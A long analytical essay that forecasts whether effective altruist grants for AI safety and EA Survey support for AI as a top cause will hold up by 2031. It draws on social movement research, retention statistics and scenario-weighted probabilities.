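EA's criterion of neglectedness implies that funders should move to other causes when a field becomes well funded. A common simplifying assumption is that each doubling of a field's spending does the same amount of good, which makes the value of an extra dollar inversely proportional to total spending. The funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gave roughly $535 million in 2025 and expected to give $1.75 billion in 2026. On this assumption, an extra dollar in 2026 would do 31 percent as much good as one in 2025. Another $1.1 billion from Anthropic's founders would cut the value of an extra dollar by a further 39 percent. Any cause where an extra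 dollar had previously done more than 61 percent as much good as in AI safety would then be a better use of money.

Coefficient Giving has behaved quite differently from what this calculation implies. It accounted for about half of the increase in 2026 because it thinks time is short, and greater urgency can outweigh a loss of neglectedness. Other causes may also become less neglected, since Coefficient Giving has increased its support for global health, and some of the Anthropic money will probably go there too. AI safety would lose its place only if its funding outgrew that of other causes by enough to offset its remaining urgency.

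If AI safety work really succeeded, the answer to Question A would probably be no. This would be good news, because the movement would be spending less on a problem that had shrunk. Success is the least likely of these endings by 2031, because it would require solutions that people trusted for systems more capable than today's. Under mainstreaming, which is more likely, governments could fund testing and new foundations could fund research, leaving Coefficient Giving with the work that neither wanted to support. Its grants could then fall below their 2026 level even as the field grew.

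Co-optation, by contrast, would favour continued funding, because a grantmaker that saw companies and officials using the language of safety without changing much would conclude that the problem was as neglected as ever. Public attention could also fade, as it did after the freeze. Casual supporters and some rival funders would then leave, but a funder that looks for neglected problems would have a reason to stay. If effective altruists have gained influence inside the laboratories, the effect on grants is unclear, because companies might take over some of the research while outside checks on those companies became more valuable.

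Together, these possibilities justify lowering the forecast for Question A by about five percentage points, mostly because of new donors. If Coefficient Giving announced that it was leaving an area of AI safety because others now funded it, the forecast should be lower still. If Anthropic's founders chose Coefficient Giving to distribute their money, the forecast should be raised instead.

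## Allowing for an AI safety movement that outgrows effective altruism

AI safety could stop depending on EA by finding new donors, or because the people who do the work stop thinking of themselves as effective altruists and recruit colleagues who never did. Sociologists use the term "spin-off" for a movement that grows out of an earlier one, using its people, ideas or organizations. Questions A and B are about EA rather than AI safety as a whole, so the forecast depends partly on what happens to a parent movement as its spin-off grows.

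### How one movement shapes another

In the 1980s, American peace campaigners took up feminist arguments and protest tactics. More of their leaders were women, and some groups adopted procedures that feminists had designed to avoid hierarchy. In *Social Movement Spillover*, Meyer and Whittier (1994) suggested four routes for this influence: coalitions between organizations, overlapping communities, activists who belonged to both movements, and changes in the wider environment, such as new political opportunities.

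All four routes connect EA to AI safety. Many AI safety groups share EA's largest grantmaker, which ties them to EA much as a coalition would. Effective altruists and rationalists use the same offices and online forums. People such as Karnofsky have moved from EA to AI safety. EA money helped build groups such as the Center for AI Safety, which governments could consult when they became interested in AI risk.

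In a well-known case of movements sharing people, about a thousand volunteers went to Mississippi in the summer of 1964 to work for Black civil rights. At least a third stayed on, according to the encyclopedia article *Freedom Summer*, while many who went home disillusioned joined the New Left and the antiwar movement. Male volunteers got the more visible organizing jobs, which made white women in the project more aware of their own unequal treatment and helped start the women's liberation movement. The sociologist Doug McAdam questioned more than a third of the volunteers for a book. He concluded, in a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews, that the summer laid the groundwork for a national network of activists, from which the women's, antiwar and student movements emerged.

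In 1995 McAdam distinguished rare "initiator" movements, which set off a wave of protest, from the more numerous spin-offs that draw inspiration from them. His examples of initiators, quoted in *Spin-off movements*, were Solidarity in Poland and the American civil rights movement. EA fits the initiator role poorly, because it set off no wave of protest and Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence before EA existed. EA mostly supplied AI safety with money, recruits and jobs, which AI safety can look for elsewhere, so EA is easier to replace than a parent movement that supplied the cause itself.

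### What happened to the parents

In *The Sequencing of Social Movements*, Minkoff (1997) tested whether the feminist movement harmed the civil rights movement that had helped to launch it. She traced 402 women's and 342 African American national organizations through successive editions of a directory, and counted protests using the New York Times index for 1955 to 1985. Each additional Black organization was associated with about 3 percent more feminist protests and 2 percent more new women's organizations two years later. Black protests encouraged feminist ones only when Democrats had the advantage in Congress. Black organizations therefore helped the feminist movement more dependably than Black protests did, which is relevant to AI safety because most of what EA has given it is organizations.

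Minkoff found no detectable effect of feminist protest on protest by its parent, the civil rights movement, after allowing for other influences, including public opinion, Black employment and the balance of parties in Congress. Before those adjustments, Black protest was lower when feminist protest was higher, with a correlation of −0.60. Feminism had no detectable effect on the founding of civil rights organizations either. She attributed the decline in Black protest to the civil rights movement's successes and to competition among its own groups. A forecaster could likewise wrongly blame the growth of AI safety for EA's two worst years because they happened at the same time. The collapse of FTX is enough to explain why those years were bad.

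However, a moderate effect could easily go undetected in thirty-one years of data. The two movements also drew largely on different people, whereas EA and AI safety compete for the same students.

The American global justice movement is a more worrying precedent. It helped shut down a World Trade Organization meeting in Seattle in 1999, then stagnated while its European counterpart flourished. In *Spillover or Spillout?*, Hadden and Tarrow (2008) blamed a more repressive atmosphere after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a politically inspired link between terrorism and cross-border activism, and "spillout", in which activists leave a movement hollow by moving to a related one, in this case the campaign against the Iraq war. According to an essay published by SSRC ten years after the attacks, many of them then joined, with high hopes, the wing of the Democratic Party around Howard Dean, a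 former governor of Vermont, and their part of the movement largely disappeared into domestic politics.

Because the three causes operated together, the case can't show how much damage spillout does by itself. But EA may face a similar combination if federal hostility continues while AI safety draws people away.

Navrátil (2010), in *Between the Spillover and the Spillout*, used a stricter test, counting a spillout as complete only when a movement's public activities, alliances and collective identity had all moved entirely from the old issue to the new one. Czech global justice activists shifted towards antiwar protest between 2003 and 2009 but kept their identity, so by this test their movement had only partly spilled out. Navrátil thinks identity is the least visible and most enduring part of a movement.

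In EA's AI work, shared identity has weakened first. Many people in the field stopped calling themselves effective altruists years ago but still depend on EA's main funder. If Navrátil is right about what holds a movement together, this part of EA is more fragile than the Czech movement was, because grants can end more abruptly than a shared identity.

A younger movement can also revive an older one. Ring-Ramirez and Earl (2021), in *Spillover Through Shared Agendas*, cite Isaac and Christiansen (2002), who argued that the civil rights movement helped to revitalize American labor organizations. But Ring-Ramirez and Earl also warn that nearly all research on spillover starts with movements already suspected of influencing each other. Cases where movements had no influence on each other are missing, so these studies cannot supply a base rate for either outcome.

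### How far AI safety has separated from EA

In October 2025 MacAskill wrote that EA could feel as if it was "getting eaten" by AI safety, which now had its own momentum and institutions. He reported that AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups on university campuses, but he gave no figures and admitted he didn't know the details of local groups. CEA helped revive several university groups that year, so the displacement was not universal.

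Some of the separation was deliberate and began before FTX failed. In June 2022 Claire Zabel, who worked on grants at Open Philanthropy, advised people recruiting for work on existential risk to talk more about the risks and less about effective altruism and longtermism. MacAskill thinks this may have been good advice at the time, but that the FTX collapse and the AI boom have since pushed the change too far.

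Newcomers can now enter AI safety without first getting involved in EA. MATS runs a fellowship that pairs them with established safety researchers, and BlueDot Impact teaches courses online. MacAskill describes MATS and similar fellowships as growing "at a prodigious pace". He also estimates that a technical safety researcher can start on about $1 million a year at some employers, including shares. Salaries that high attract people who have no interest in donating 10% of their income. Some of them still encounter EA's ideas, since BlueDot has added AI-enabled coups, one of MacAskill's main concerns, to a reading list.

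Campaign groups are further from EA's usual way of working. PauseAI organizes volunteers and protests for a halt to development of the most powerful AI systems, and ControlAI lobbies legislators and campaigns in public. People can support either group without having an opinion about other EA causes, such as malaria or farmed animals. These groups come closest to the related but differently organized movement that Hadden and Tarrow had in mind. If AI ever produces the mass movement that JWS thought might replace EA, that movement will probably resemble PauseAI more than a grantmaker.

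The share of AI safety workers who identify with EA is much harder to establish. MacAskill quotes a list by Caleb Parikh of EA Funds of 13 influential people in the field who have written on the EA Forum and whom Parikh considers at least "EA-adjacent". They include founders of METR, Redwood Research and Epoch AI. The list is good evidence that people close to EA built much of the field, but it provides little evidence about recent recruits. Parikh was also looking for people with EA connections, so he had no reason to list influential people without them.

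The number of effective altruists in AI safety could grow while their share of the field fell. For example, a field of 1,000 people might include 600 who identify with EA. If another 1,000 join and 250 of them identify with EA, the number rises to 850, but the share drops from 60 to 42.5 percent.

Money has moved away from EA more slowly. The table uses rough estimates from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* and shows how much the result depends on who counts as EA-linked.

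| Funders counted as EA-linked | Share of listed grants, 2025 | Expected share, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving only | 75% | 57% |
| Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy | 86% | 77% |
| Those two, Macroscopic Ventures and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 98% | 85% |

By the widest definition, almost all of the fall in EA's share is due to the OpenAI Foundation's arrival as a funder. The estimates leave out AI companies' own research and the budgets of government institutes, so EA's share of all AI safety spending is lower than estimated. But independent safety groups still get most of their money from donors with ties to EA, and few could operate without it.

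### MacAskill's three futures

MacAskill disagreed with two attitudes to EA that he had encountered. People heavily involved in AI safety often treated EA as a movement that had served its purpose and could fade away. Others wanted EA to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving.

He proposed instead that EA take on the whole transition to a world with AGI, including problems that AI safety groups mostly leave alone, such as AI-assisted coups, the welfare of AI systems, persuasion by AI and the governance of space. He suggested that these newer causes take up 30 percent or more of EA's teaching material, and that the share of effective altruists working mainly on them start at about 15 percent and rise to 30 percent or more. He argued that these causes are more neglected, because AI safety has fellowships and high salaries, while almost nobody is training people to work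 on them.

He thought this applied especially to students. A typical member of a university group is 20 and needs about three years before contributing much to AI safety, which may be too late if AGI arrives soon. Work on power and institutions would still matter after AGI. The best objection he had heard was that AI safety groups could use a boom in interest that an EA group would miss. He therefore favored both kinds of group on a campus, with shared events.

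One reader replied that MacAskill had put too much weight on new ideas and too little on practical work, and pointed out that GiveWell had raised a record $310 million from donors other than Open Philanthropy. Another answered that EA's organizations can do well while the movement does badly, because intellectual excitement attracted talented people in the first place. A former student organizer thought EA undervalued organizers and had no way to hold its leaders to account. If that is right, new causes would not fix the problem.

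Some people in the fields MacAskill wanted EA to enter were reluctant to welcome it. One researcher said they would not press a button that doubled the number of people working on these problems if all the newcomers leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. EA was early to the last set of AI causes, but that doesn't guarantee it will lead the next set.

### Drained or revived?

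The reader of Reardon's post who had found EA less useful since 2022 also made the clearest case that AI safety's success weakens EA. The reader asked why anyone who works on something else should belong to EA if it has decided that working on AI does the most good. Many of these people agree that AI is the most important problem, but they have spent years training for other careers, often on EA's advice, and don't plan to start again. Someone who can attend two conferences a year may learn more at a global health conference than at one where most people want to discuss AI.

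The loss of global health specialists could reinforce itself, since each one who stays away makes the conference less useful to the next. Reardon replied that EA had never offered established specialists more than their own fields did. He thinks it helps people choose a field early on and stay motivated later, and that it can still do both even if most members choose AI. That is a fair answer for students, but it gives a 35-year-old epidemiologist a weaker reason to come back.

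The figures for 2025 and early 2026 don't show effective altruism losing money or people. In a talk at EA Global in San Francisco, MacAskill gave a provisional estimate that donations to highly effective organizations of all kinds had grown by about 40 percent in a year, to nearly $2 billion. More than 1,000 people had taken a Giving What We Can pledge, up 24 percent. Fifty people pledged on one day of the conference, more than in the organization's whole first year.

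AI safety may have contributed to this growth by making EA look farsighted and by enriching some of its supporters. MacAskill expects hundreds of people with AI shares to have very large sums to give away. But he counts anyone who acts on EA's way of thinking as part of EA, whether or not they use the name, so an AI researcher who drops the label still counts, and a drain of people from EA would be hard to detect.

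The evidence so far fits a partial spillout better than a hollowing-out. EA has lost a good deal of its talent and some of its campus presence to AI safety, but its giving and membership have grown. The people it is losing may mostly be established people in other causes, whose departure would be slow to show up in pledge totals and conference attendance.

### When the field grows and EA's part shrinks

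AI safety could double in size by 2031 and Question A could still resolve as no. Coefficient Giving and EA Funds would need to grant about $1.13 billion that year to match their 2026 level after inflation. That would be a smaller share of the field's grants if the total were larger.

| All AI safety grants in 2031 | Share needed for a yes on Question A |
|---|---|
| $1.75 billion, as expected in 2026 | 65% |
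| $2.5 billion | 45% |
| $4 billion | 28% |
| $8 billion | 14% |

Coefficient Giving's expected share in 2026 is 57 percent. If the field grew to $4 billion and that share fell by half, the answer would be a very narrow yes. If the share fell to 25 percent of the same $4 billion, the answer would be no, although the field would have more than twice as much money as in 2026. Conversely, if other funders left after a fall in AI share prices, Coefficient Giving could keep its grants steady while the field shrank.

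MacAskill's three futures would affect the two questions differently.

| Future for EA | Question A: grants | Question B: survey |
|---|---|---|
| It fades as a legacy movement | Could still be yes, if its funder stays committed | Probably no, or void if the survey ends |
| It returns to health and animals | Little direct effect | Probably no |
| It takes on the wider transition to AGI | Less likely to be yes if money moves to AI topics outside the published totals | More likely to be yes |

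In the last row, EA could care more about AI than ever and still fail Question A, because grants for AI welfare or preventing coups may not count as technical safety, security or fieldbuilding. Question B would be easier to pass, because a top rating for any of several AI causes would count.

Even modest departures could change the answer to Question B. If 350 of 1,000 respondents give AI the top rating, and 100 of those 350 leave for AI safety jobs and stop answering the survey, the share giving AI the top rating falls from 35 to 28 percent. If 100 people who prefer other causes leave instead, it rises to 39 percent. The share would also fall if students joined AI safety groups instead of EA groups, because they would never enter the sample.

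AI's average rating continued to rise between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, when many AI researchers were distancing themselves from EA, so their departures had not yet outweighed the other influences on the rating. Deducting two or three percentage points from the forecast for Question B seems enough, mainly to account for students who no longer come into contact with EA. Question A needs no further deduction because its forecast already includes a five-point deduction for new donors, and a larger one would count the same money twice. The deduction for Question B should grow if recent recruits rate AI lower in the 2026 survey than people who joined before 2022 do, once Rethink Priorities adjusts for engagement.

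## Projecting generational turnover

By 2031, many of the people who answered the 2024 EA Survey will have left effective altruism, and others will have replaced them. A forecaster can project support for AI safety from who is entering and who is leaving if members keep the views they arrived with, but much less reliably if they change their minds.

### Generations and entry cohorts

In the 1920s the sociologist Karl Mannheim argued that people who live through the same upheaval when young can form a generation with a lasting outlook of its own, but only if they recognize what they have in common. People of the same age can also draw opposite conclusions from the same events. Milkman (2017) found that four American movements, among them Black Lives Matter, all reflected the experience of Millennials but differed in who led them and how they organized. The median respondent to the 2024 EA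 Survey was 31, so effective altruism is largely a Millennial movement too, but that is little help in predicting what its members will think of AI.

Whittier (1997), in *Political Generations, Micro-Cohorts, and the Transformation of Social Movements*, grouped activists by when they joined a movement instead of when they were born. Her case was the women's movement in Columbus, Ohio, from 1969 to 1992. She proposed that each cohort keeps a consistent collective identity over time and that cohorts differ because they join under different conditions. On her account, a movement changes as new cohorts replace old ones, so it can change a great deal even if none of its members do.

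Whittier claimed only that replacement contributes to change, alongside a movement's organizations and political opportunities. She studied one movement in one city, and offered her propositions as questions to ask about other movements.

### Effective altruism's four cohorts

EA's history suggests four cohorts based on when people joined. Events mark the boundaries between them, and nobody has shown that the members of each cohort think of themselves as a group.

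People who joined before about 2015 entered a movement focused on giving, with a pledge, charity ratings and the idea of earning to give. *GWWC's Giving Multiplier*, an outside evaluation of Giving What We Can, found that earlier pledgers give more than later ones, probably because the early movement attracted the most zealous people. This pattern fits Whittier's account.

Those who joined between about 2015 and 2019 found a movement that talked more about careers and the long-term future. Members' priorities also varied with how they joined. In 2019, according to Rethink Charity, people who got into EA through 80,000 Hours had 1.9 times the odds of giving AI a higher rating. People who came through The Life You Can Save, which promotes giving to global poverty charities, had 2.3 times the odds of giving poverty a higher rating. Some of them presumably chose a route that matched their existing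 views.

Many of the people who joined effective altruism during the 2020–22 boom, when money was plentiful, were students. The undergraduate share of survey respondents fell from 17.7 percent in 2020 to 9.4 percent in 2024.

The newest cohort joined after FTX collapsed and ChatGPT made AI a public issue. Its members were about 28 on average when they got involved, compared with about 25 for the earliest cohorts. People who joined in 2024 rated their satisfaction with the community at 7.55 out of 10, compared with 6.25 for those who joined before 2010. New members have had less time to be disappointed, so their higher satisfaction may not last. Overall average satisfaction changed little, from 7.26 in 2020 to 7.11 in 2024.

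The survey's age figures give an estimate of how much replacement has already happened. The average respondent was 27 in 2014 and 32 in 2024. If nobody had joined or left, the average would have risen by ten years, so younger people joining and older members leaving offset about half of the ageing. The estimate is rough because different people answer each time, and about 40 percent fewer answered in 2024 than in 2022.

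### Do members change their minds?

In a 2019 Rethink Charity survey, 42 percent of 1,944 respondents said they now prioritized a different cause from the one they favored when they joined effective altruism. Most of the switchers had left global poverty, and slightly more than half had moved to the long-term future. Among respondents who picked the long-term future when forced to choose one broad cause, 55 percent had switched since joining, compared with only 16 percent of those who picked global poverty.

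By 2019, then, most supporters of long-term causes were converts, and replacement alone cannot explain that. Whittier might answer that she was writing about identity, not policy preferences. Someone who moves from malaria to AI can still see herself as a person who follows the evidence, and if Toner is right that EA is a question, switching causes is part of that identity.

The 2024 survey is also evidence against large differences between cohorts. After its analysts controlled for engagement, age and other characteristics, the year people joined had no substantial relationship with how they would divide EA's resources among long-term, human and animal causes, although their level of engagement did.

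A cohort's average views can also change because people leave. *EA Survey 2020* reported that earlier cohorts were more engaged, but could not rule out that this was because their less engaged members had left. In the following survey, *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* found that 47 percent of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to long-term causes and 13 percent only to near-term ones. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26 and 31 percent. If less engaged people leave sooner, the share of each cohort that favors long-term causes will grow every year even if nobody changes their mind.

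Conversion probably did at least as much as replacement to raise AI's standing up to 2019. The later evidence is harder to interpret because people who disliked the turn towards AI may have stopped answering the surveys. Rethink Priorities could partly settle this by publishing AI's ratings in every survey, broken down by the year respondents joined. A steady rise among people who joined in 2012 would suggest conversion or selective exit, while flat ratings would support Whittier's account of change through replacement.

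### How long people stay

Estimates of how many people stay in effective altruism vary enormously, mainly because researchers have followed different people and defined leaving differently. *More empirical data on value drift* (Todd, 2020) reviewed six sources, several of them lists of names that Todd and his colleagues checked from their own knowledge. *EA Survey 2018 Series* (Hurford) matched email addresses across years of the EA Survey. It also compared the number of people who took an early survey with the number who later said they had joined by then. *Some 2021 CEA retention statistics* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2021) checked whether people who used the Centre's programs in 2020 came back. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) tracked how many pledgers still recorded donations.

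The table converts each result into a yearly rate where possible, on the assumption that people leave at a constant pace.

| Group | Source | Share still involved | Yearly rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 people giving about half their income | Todd | 56% after 5 years | 89% | One man's acquaintances; giving less counts as leaving |
| 22 people giving about a tenth | Todd | 36% after 5 years | 82% | Same |
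| CEA's 2011 team (17 people) | Todd | 82% after 9 years | 98% | Tiny group |
| Early staff of another EA organization | Todd | 86% after about 6 years | 98% | Tiny group |
| Guests at a 2014 weekend retreat (69) | Todd | 86% after 6 years | 97% | Colleagues judged who had left |
| People with large career changes (about 27) | Todd | 100% after about 2 years | 100% | Short period; very committed people |
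| Survey takers, counted by joining date | Hurford | About 60% after 4–5 years | 88–90% | Early members may miss either survey |
| Survey takers, matched by email | Hurford | 27% after 1 year, 15% after 3 | 27–53% | People change or omit addresses |
| Giving What We Can members, 2014 | Hurford | 74% after 5 years | 94% | Extrapolates from one year |
| Giving What We Can members in the 2018 survey | Todd | 73% keeping the pledge | None | Range of 45–88%; keener members answer |
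| Users of CEA's programs in 2020 | Centre for Effective Altruism | 50–70% by part-way through 2021 | 50–70% | Relies mostly on email addresses |
| EA staff at a virtual conference | Centre for Effective Altruism | 95% | 95% | Covers only employees |
| People who took the 10% pledge | Whitfield | 59% recording gifts in the first year, about 30% after 5 | 87% | Recording is optional |

Engagement explains much of the spread in dropout rates. Six years after the 2014 retreat, one of the 24 speakers had dropped out, compared with a fifth of the other guests. Todd concluded that over five years, about 10 percent of the most committed and socially connected members would leave or become less involved, as would 20 percent of the 2,000 most engaged people and 40 percent of pledgers with little other involvement. He also thought that people who had stayed for five years would leave at a lower rate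 afterwards.

Those estimates assumed that EA would continue in roughly its current form, and Todd warned that its record might be unusually good because it had not yet had a major scandal. FTX failed two years later. He was also unsure whether members would leave once they had children and mortgages, since most were then under 35. The median respondent of 2024 will be 38 in 2031, so the forecast covers the ages he was least sure about.

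Giving What We Can has the best recent data. Whitfield fitted this formula to the share of pledgers who record a donation *t* years after pledging:

P(t) = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52ᵗ

The share of pledgers who record a gift in a given year starts at 59 percent, falls to 44 percent a year later and reaches 29 percent after five years, close to a floor of 28 percent. Over a giving life of 35 years, the average pledger would record a gift in about ten of them. More than nine tenths of those gifts come from the 28 percent who never stop giving, so the organization depends heavily on them.

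Some pledgers keep giving without reporting it, and a few have said so publicly. But Whitfield's team surveyed people who had recorded nothing, found no clear sign that most of them were donating, and raised the recorded total by only 14 percent to allow for missing gifts. *GWWC's 2025 Impact Evaluation* found that pledgers drop out even faster than this. It also found that those who stay give more over time, so donations can hold steady while the number of donors falls.

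In the 2024 survey, 86 percent of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years and 5 percent thought they wouldn't. People who had already left could not answer. How highly respondents rated AI made little difference to whether they expected to stay, which is more useful for Question B.

### Who takes over the organizations

Most of these studies would count a grantmaker who moved to Anthropic as still involved, since Todd counted people as having stayed if they took other jobs with a plausible social purpose. High retention can therefore hide a loss of senior staff from movement organizations. AI companies can pay far more than charities, and Karnofsky, who once led what is now Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic.

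CEA's staff changes quickly. Fourteen people left in 2025, equal to a third of its staff at the start of the year, and if all the new hires stayed, more than half of its December staff had joined that year. Zach and Oscar say that most departures followed poor performance or a mismatch with the new strategy, but some people left for better opportunities. They also describe fierce competition for the few people who have the skills and know the movement.

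Leadership turnover has not put AI specialists in charge of CEA. Loic Watine, who now directs EA Funds, came from Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organization that tests antipoverty programs. Rory Fenton, the director of strategy, came from Innovate Animal Ag and had earlier worked for One Acre Fund, which supports African farmers. Hiring from outside reduces dependence on a few long-standing insiders, but newcomers have less reason to protect commitments they did not make.

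For Question A, the person who leads AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving matters far more than the turnover of ordinary members. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this person has a 10 percent chance of leaving each year, and that one successor in ten would cut the program sharply. The chance of a departure within five years is then 41 percent, and the chance of a successor who cuts the program is about 4 percent. Even if a cut ruled out a yes, this would lower a 50 percent forecast by only two points. The funder's AI grants kept growing after Karnofsky left, so a larger deduction would need evidence that his successors are less committed.

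### The size of a movement that keeps replacing itself

Take an invented movement that gains 1,000 people a year and keeps 85 percent of its members. It stops growing when the 15 percent who leave equal the 1,000 who join. In general,

steady size = yearly entrants / (1 − yearly retention)

which gives 1,000 / 0.15, or about 6,670 members. If retention falls to 80 percent, the steady size is 5,000, a quarter smaller. To stay at 6,670, the movement would have to recruit about 1,330 people a year, a third more than before.

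The movement would shrink gradually, closing a fifth of the remaining gap to its new level each year, so it would still have about 5,550 members after five years. Successful recruitment can also hide poor retention for a while, so CEA's growth in 2025 is weak evidence of how many earlier members stayed.

Both rates are plausible for ordinary members. They are slightly below the rates for survey takers and pledgers, and well above the rate for users of CEA's programs. They would be far too low for the committed core. A model that separated ordinary members from the core would be more accurate, because losing a hundred newsletter readers and losing a hundred researchers have very different effects on AI safety.

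### What new members could do to Question B

Replacement changes overall opinion only if the people who join hold different views from those who leave. Suppose the invented movement has 6,670 members, and 35 percent give AI the top rating, as in the 2024 survey. Over a year, 1,000 people leave and 1,000 join. If 30 percent of those leaving and 45 percent of those joining give AI the top rating, the movement loses 300 such members and gains 450. Even if nobody changes their mind, their share of the movement rises from 35 to just over 37 percent.

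The next table extends this from 2024 to 2031. It assumes that the movement's size is steady and that people who leave are as committed to AI safety as everyone else. The second assumption fits the survey's finding about who expects to stay.

| Entrants who give AI the top rating | Share in 2031 if 85% stay each year | Share in 2031 if 80% stay |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 28% | 27% |
| 35% | 35% | 35% |
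| 45% | 42% | 43% |
| 55% | 49% | 51% |

Retention greatly affects the movement's size but hardly affects its opinion over seven years. The views of new members matter much more, especially where recruitment is fast. EA Netherlands estimates that about 300 of its 750 active members were new in its latest grant period, after it began advertising its introductory course on Instagram. Among the people it reached, the share who had heard of EA but never engaged with it rose from 41 to 64 percent.

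The newest entrants may be keener on AI than existing members. About 24 percent of the most recent cohort in the 2024 survey first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours, a larger share than in any earlier cohort, and 80,000 Hours has since shifted its focus to AGI. But newcomers tend to be less engaged, and so are probably less keen on AI. Students who join AI safety groups on campus instead of EA groups won't count as EA entrants, though the forecast already includes a deduction for them.

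It seems reasonable to guess that around 40 percent of new members will give AI the top rating, which would bring the share among all members to about 38 percent by 2031. That exceeds the threshold by little more than the survey's margin of error, so it justifies raising the probability of a yes on Question B by about five percentage points. Members changing their top cause could easily undo the gain. Even with entrants at 40 percent, AI's share would stay at 35 percent if a net 0.75 percent of members stopped giving it the top rating each year, and far more people than that changed causes in EA's first decade.

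## Combining the evidence into a forecast for 2031

There is about a 41 percent chance that AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving and EA Funds in 2031 will at least match those of 2026 after inflation (Question A). If there is a usable EA Survey, there is about a 59 percent chance that at least 35 percent of respondents will give AI the top rating (Question B). Many of the inputs to these forecasts are judgments, and anyone can repeat the calculation with different ones.

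### Starting points

None of the historical comparisons tracked what a movement spent on a single cause, so they can't provide a base rate for Question A. The age of the spending is a better starting point. EA funders have made AI grants for 11 years, and Gott's rule, which uses only age, gives that grantmaking a 69 percent chance (11/16) of lasting five more. If it lasts, a forecaster who knew nothing else would give it an even chance of being larger than in 2026, so the overall chance of larger grantmaking in 2031 is about 34 percent.

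The forecast for Question B starts at 60 percent, the chance that a new sample would reach the threshold if opinion had not changed since 2024. Adding about five points for new members who favor AI safety and subtracting two or three for students who join AI safety groups instead of EA gives about 62 percent.

### Four scenarios

The scenarios must not overlap, or the calculation will count some futures twice. Asking three questions in order assigns every future to exactly one scenario.

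1. In 2031, is government action or the withdrawal of its main donors severely restricting Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking? If so, the scenario is "the work shrinks under pressure", whatever else has happened.
2. If not, does a movement still operate under the EA name, with conferences at least half as large as in 2025? If it doesn't, the scenario is "the label fades", while donors and staff carry on with AI.
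3. If it does, does AI still get at least as many top ratings as any other cause in the latest EA Survey? If so, the scenario is "AI stays first", and otherwise it is "EA turns to other causes".

**The work shrinks under pressure (20 percent).** There is about a 10 percent chance that government action will hamper the grants in 2031, and about the same chance that Tuna and Moskovitz will withdraw. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent. This is lower than the 31 percent chance that Gott's rule gives for the grantmaking ending, because the rule doesn't account for the couple's record or their plan to spend nearly all their wealth. The estimate shouldn't be much lower than 20 percent, because two people can change their minds and a fall in technology shares could shrink their fortune.

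**The label fades (20 percent).** By the same rule, a 17-year-old movement has a 77 percent chance of lasting five more years. Keeping its conferences at least half their 2025 size is harder than surviving, but they have been growing, so a three-quarters chance seems fair. That splits the remaining 80 percent into 60 percent for the conferences staying that large and 20 percent for the label fading.

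**AI stays first (45 percent) or EA turns to other causes (15 percent).** AI led global health by only five points in 2024, so its place is not secure. But 80,000 Hours steers many newcomers into the movement, and all 12 posts in the newsletter archive of 80,000 Hours (2026) from 24 September to 30 November concern AI. Peter Singer, by contrast, describes AI safety as one element of EA and "not the majority element" in Associated Press' *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement*. In an earlier Associated Press story, he called the new AI fortunes a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty. If many Anthropic employees agree with him, the movement's money and attention could shift toward reducing poverty. That could happen by 2031, but AI is more likely to keep the lead it has built up over a decade.

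### The chance of a yes in each scenario

Question A has only a 55 percent probability even if AI stays first, because 2026 is a high baseline. Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from that year. They include its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organization. Start-up grants of that size are hard to repeat every year, and new foundations may take over some of the work.

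The case for a yes is that the program is now limited by staff time, which Coefficient Giving names as its main constraint, and not by money. The post *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that finding and recruiting founders for missing projects takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. Grantmakers hired in 2027 could therefore raise the total for years. The same post projects about $1 billion for AI in 2026 from Good Ventures alone, plus money from dozens of other funders. Gifts that pass through Coefficient Giving can count toward Question A, and its 2025 letter reports that the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled that year.

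If the EA label fades, the chance is slightly lower, at 50 percent, because the funder can manage without the name but would lose a source of founders and staff. If EA turns to other causes, the chance is 30 percent, since evidence that persuaded members to leave AI would probably reach the grantmakers too. If EA comes under pressure, the chance is 10 percent, midway between 20 percent if the government acts and almost zero if the donors leave.

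If AI stays first, the chance for Question B is 80 percent rather than higher, because AI could lead with less than 35 percent of top ratings if opinion spread among more causes. The chance falls to 45 percent if the label fades, since AI's keenest supporters may be the first to stop answering the survey. It is 55 percent under pressure, because cutting grants wouldn't by itself change what people believe. If another cause overtakes AI, the chance is 10 percent rather than zero, because respondents can give several causes the top rating. The chance of a usable survey also ranges from 95 percent if AI stays first to 50 percent if the label fades.

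Each contribution in the table is the product of the probabilities to its left that apply to that question.

| Scenario | Probability | Yes on A | Contribution to A | Usable survey | Yes on B, given a survey | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI stays first | 45% | 55% | 24.8% | 95% | 80% | 34.2% |
| The label fades | 20% | 50% | 10.0% | 50% | 45% | 4.5% |
| The work shrinks under pressure | 20% | 10% | 2.0% | 80% | 55% | 8.8% |
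| EA turns to other causes | 15% | 30% | 4.5% | 90% | 10% | 1.4% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **41%** | **82%** | | **49%** |

Question B therefore has a 49 percent chance of resolving yes, a 33 percent chance of resolving no and an 18 percent chance of being void. If the survey exists, the chance of yes is 59 percent (49 divided by 82). If the two questions are independent within each scenario, there is about a 22 percent chance that both resolve yes.

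The forecast for Question A is seven points above its starting point, mostly because of the funder's announced plans. The forecast for Question B is slightly below its starting point because the scenarios include the possibility that EA loses interest in AI.

| Input | Data or judgment? |
|---|---|
| Ages of EA and its AI grantmaking | Data, but the start dates are debatable |
| AI's 35 percent of top ratings in 2024 | Data |
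| AI grants of over $1 billion in 2026 | The funder's own projection |
| Three-quarters chance that EA keeps operating under its name | Gott's rule, adjusted by judgment |
| 10 percent each for government action and donor withdrawal | Judgment |
| Three-quarters chance that AI stays first if EA does | Judgment, informed by the survey |
| Chance of a usable survey | Judgment, informed by the two-year schedule |
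| Chance of a yes in each scenario | Judgment |

### How far the answer moves

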